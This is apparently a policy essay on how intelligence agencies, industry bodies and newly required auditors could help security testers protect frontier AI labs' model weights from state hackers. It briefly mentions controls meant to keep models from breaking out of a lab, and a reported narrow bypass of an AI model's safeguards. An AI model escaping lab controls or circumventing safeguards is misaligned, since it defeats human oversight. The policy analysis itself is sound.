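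A tester can learn from a list of software flaws that a backup program has a hole, but would need intelligence about hackers to learn that a foreign ministry's contractors have noticed it, or what they would do once inside. The list could still help a lab like Anthropic, which says its safeguards don't cover state attackers with chains of unknown flaws. If a lab learned of two such flaws in its own software, its testers could try using them together. They would need permission from whoever reported the flaws, because a careless test might reveal them before anyone had fixed them.

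The same order asks companies to let the government see advanced models a month before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also examines unreleased models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early versions so it could assess their capabilities and security, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. "Security" here refers to the AI programs themselves. The results might show what a thief could do with a stolen model, which affects how hard a foreign government would try to steal it, but not whether the theft would succeed.

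The labs also have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers. Hersman mentions it, along with the Commerce Department's centre, as a body that can alert the authorities to AI risks through voluntary sharing. Members could also warn each other about intruders. Such warnings could be especially useful to testers, because hackers who fail to get into one leading lab are quite likely to try another.

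| Channel | State in early December 2026 | What it mainly carries |
|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 partnerships | Deadline passed on 3 October; agencies need not announce them | Possibly threat intelligence, exercises and help with vetting |
| Super Intelligence Security Center | Open, under its new name | Advice and collaboration on securing AI |
| AI-ISAC | Apparently still a plan | Warnings about threats to AI |
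| Clearinghouse | Set up in July | Software flaws that AI has found |
| Commerce Department's testing centre | Open | Findings about models |
| Frontier Model Forum | Open | Voluntary reports of AI risks |

### What labs can find out for themselves

Google and Microsoft need these channels less than their rivals do, because Google owns Mandiant and Microsoft has its own threat analysts. Google's AI testers wouldn't need a subscription to use the indicators and general know-how that Mandiant keeps from its investigations.

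Having good analysts in-house doesn't guarantee good security. Microsoft had plenty in 2023, yet a customer was the first to notice Storm-0558's intrusion.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no subsidiary like Mandiant, but they can buy reports and hire people from intelligence agencies, as security firms have done for years. A former officer can't repeat secrets, but will know how long a real team would wait and how much effort it would put into a valuable target. This judgement is hard to get from published reports, and it lets a lab reject a test plan in which the spies are less patient and thorough than real ones.

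Every lab that sells access to a model can also learn from what hackers ask it, a source that security firms mostly lack. Suppose the programmer in the turbine case asks a chatbot to repair a script that steals backup passwords. The lab that runs the chatbot can see the request, the broken script and the corrected version, possibly before the hackers have used it on anyone. This is closer to what an agency sees from inside a hacker's workstation than to what a firm sees from a victim's network. The lab's testers could then try the method on the lab.

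But the lab sees only what hackers choose to type. They can open accounts under false names and divide the work into requests that look innocent. They can also download a model with public weights and run it on their own machines, where no lab can watch. The most careful groups have the strongest reason to do this, so testers will learn more from a lab's records about mediocre state hackers than about the ones RAND's Level 5 is meant to keep out.

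### How a warning reaches an outside tester

Suppose the NSA warns a lab in January about its backup system. The lab has already hired a testing company for a threat-led test in March. Nobody at the NSA has heard of the company, so the testers will learn of the warning only if the lab tells them.

If the warning is an unclassified tearline with no conditions, the lab can forward it to its testers. If two cleared employees heard it in a secure room, they can't pass it on, but they can ask the agency for a version that the testers may see. The agency would then have to do extra work for people it doesn't know, and March is only two months away. The lab could avoid some of this by naming its testing company when it negotiates the partnership and asking for every warning in a form that the testers can use.

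Under NSPM-11, an agency could also partner directly with a testing company, because Section 4(c) refers to "private-sector companies" rather than AI developers. A single briefing to a company that tests three labs could improve all three tests. But the memorandum doesn't mention outside testers of labs, and neither do the published descriptions of the clearinghouse and the Commerce Department's agreement. Officials who think of "industry" as the handful of firms that train the models may never consider partnering with a testing company.

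The memorandum also orders work on an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people outside government who can help with federal AI problems when needed. A skilled tester might join and see intelligence in that role. This would make them a better tester in general, but clearance rules would still bar them from sharing secrets with their next client.

### The auditors due by New Year's Eve

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also promised to bring in external auditors. On 29 September 2026 they signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. Each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor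 model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

This is a job for someone who examines models. The companies are also to announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That phrase is about the risk that a model might break out of a lab, whereas a security tester wants to know whether hackers can break in. The White House statement, as reported, includes no offer of threat intelligence to the auditors, and they wouldn't need much to do the job it describes.

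A lab could ask the auditor who already checks what a model can reach inside the network to report also on which staff and machines can reach the weights, since the auditor will learn this anyway. This would also address Anthropic's complaint about RAND's outside rating. But an auditor with access and no intelligence would be checking the lab's security without knowing which attackers to expect.

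The timetable leaves little room for a proper test. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. In the Bank of England's scheme, the threat reports alone take about ten weeks. If an auditor hired on 31 December started such a report the same day, it would be ready around 11 March, before any test attacks had begun. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a lab could still ask for a slower and better examination.

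### Hersman's case for a permanent centre

In July 2026 Rebecca Hersman, the former Pentagon official who proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center, argued that the government and the labs had been making up the rules as they went. Her main example was Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had restricted to selected defenders because of the model's hacking ability. On 12 June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its safeguarded version, Fable. Anthropic disputed the reason, which it described as a narrow way around the safeguards, and restored access at the end of the month. Hersman calls this a "pickup game" and says the two sides had no shared set of facts.

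Hersman cites similar proposals from three institutes. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues for sharing national-security intelligence with leading AI developers. CNAS recommends that the government expand its information-sharing with the AI industry. Going by Hersman's descriptions, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's proposal would help testers most directly, because a fusion point might gather information about risks without sending any back.

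Hersman wants information to move in both directions. The labs would supply suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, findings about what their models can do, and evidence that foreigners are targeting them. They wouldn't hand over trade secrets or logs that identify users. In return they would get classified threat information through cleared staff, secure rooms and secure computers. She thinks that NSPM-11 leaves too much to separate, temporary partnerships, and that a permanent centre would let people practise working together before a crisis.

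Companies and agencies could share the cost and lend each other staff. Hersman also suggests a reserve of vetted experts whom the government could call up for short periods, an idea she takes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A commercial tester would fit most naturally into this part of the plan, although she doesn't propose it for that purpose.

Hersman's proposal is weaker for testers because it would begin with biological risks. She reasons that companies already have ways to share information about cyber attacks, "at least at the unclassified level". That is true, but testers already have plenty of unclassified information and lack the classified part, such as how hackers behave after an alarm.

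### Who would staff it, and who would trust it?

A centre needs people who understand both AI and spying. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the best models. If so, the same experts would have to test new models, handle the encryption problem and brief the labs, and opening a centre wouldn't increase their number.

On 4 October, Trump announced the most prominent new effort, an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and infrastructure operators. It does not include CISA, which has experience working with companies. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted CISA's absence the next day. A month later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was still absent and that experts warned the group could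 stumble without it. The task force also has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). These problems are reasons to expect delay more than failure, because there are so few labs to advise that even a small team could do a lot if somebody protected its time.

Trust may be harder to find, because a lab that lets the NSA test its network shows its weaknesses to an agency that also helps decide whether the lab's next model comes out on time. Executives could reasonably fear that a bad result would delay a release. A delay wouldn't prevent theft, since hackers can steal an unreleased model. Hersman admits that trust is low after the "seemingly punitive and arbitrary" handling of Mythos. She proposes a firewall to stop officials from using shared information to punish a company, and legal protection for companies that take part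 in good faith. Companies would have more reason to trust those promises if they were written into a statute rather than a memorandum that nobody can enforce.

Civil-liberties groups distrust the arrangement for other reasons. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in NSPM-11. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates protested the secrecy around model reviews and urged Trump in September to publish the framework the government uses for them. Some secrecy is unavoidable when protecting a source inside a hacker's computer, but it is much harder to justify for rules, such as those on what a lab may tell the government about its users.

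Hersman would limit what the labs hand over and give the centre written rules on information about Americans, modelled on those of the National Counterterrorism Center. These limits wouldn't solve the problem with vetting, which is also on NSPM-11's list. If an agency warns a lab about an engineer based on a secret intercept, the lab will probably keep that person away from the weights. That may stop a spy, but if the agency has confused two people with the same name, the engineer won't be able to see the evidence and correct the mistake.
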